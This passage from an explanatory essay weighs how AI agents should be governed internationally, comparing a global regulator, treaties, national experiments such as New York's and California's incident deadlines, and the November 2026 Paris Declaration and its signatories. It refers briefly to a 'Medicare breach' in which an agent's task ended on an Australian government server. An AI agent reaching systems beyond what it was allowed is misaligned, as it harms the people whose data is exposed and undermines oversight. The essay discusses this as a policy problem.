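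The second Brookings article, Signé and Yee Amezaga's *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, is specifically about agents and describes how they strain existing models of governance and what practical oversight should look like. The Medicare case is a good example of this strain because a task that began inside an American company ended on an Australian government server, and neither country's rules made anyone responsible for telling the other country.

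Others want binding international rules. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The case for such a regulator is that a company under commercial pressure can ignore a shared vocabulary or a voluntary form. OpenAI, for example, was free to choose when to write to Australia. A common rule could have required it to call within three days and set a penalty for delay.

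Supporters of common tools can reply that a treaty takes years and may settle on whatever its least willing party accepts, a danger also raised in the Brookings discussion. A treaty without the United States or China would leave out the countries where most leading developers are based. New law may also be less necessary than it seems. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, published an argument that global governance of agents should build on existing international law that isn't specific to AI. Existing law could help decide which duties states owe each other after a breach, but it wouldn't determine how many complaints a laboratory in Seoul should use when it tests an agent.

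A third position is that national differences are useful while nobody knows which methods work. The American judge Louis Brandeis made the classic argument in 1932, writing that a single state could serve as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. For agents, New York could learn whether a 72-hour deadline produces earlier warnings or more half-finished reports, and California whether 15 days is too slow. If every country adopted the same test today, they might all adopt one that misses the split payment.

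The Medicare breach is a problem for this argument because the risk wasn't confined to the place running the experiment. Regulators also learn little from experiments if nobody can compare the results, and New York and California will each publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents they review. Small companies pay much of the cost of differing rules, as they do with separate European standards. Variety is therefore easier to defend for test methods and pass marks, where countries still have a lot to learn, than for incident definitions, incident forms or the address where companies send warnings.

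### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Several governments and companies tried to agree on some of this common ground in Paris on 9 November 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It also commits them to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and creating a shared public repository.

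The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A developer could probably turn an evaluator away and still claim to have kept this promise. A firmer passage commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", with independent evaluation. An authority could therefore recognise a foreign standard, but the declaration doesn't require any authority to do so or to accept another country's test results.

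The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including between governments. They set no deadline and name no contact points, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. An incident like the Medicare breach could happen again without clearly breaking any of these commitments.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), although the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to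 new endorsements. This may explain the difference, though the Canadian page also lists one company, Sakana AI, that the Dutch page omits. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither includes Singapore or South Korea.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement power. The declaration's defenders could answer that voluntary commitments can get companies to publish comparable results before any law requires it. The Singapore company might benefit if its American supplier has signed, because it could show retailers a standard report on the model without negotiating for one. The report would cover only the model, so the company would still need its own tests of the agent.
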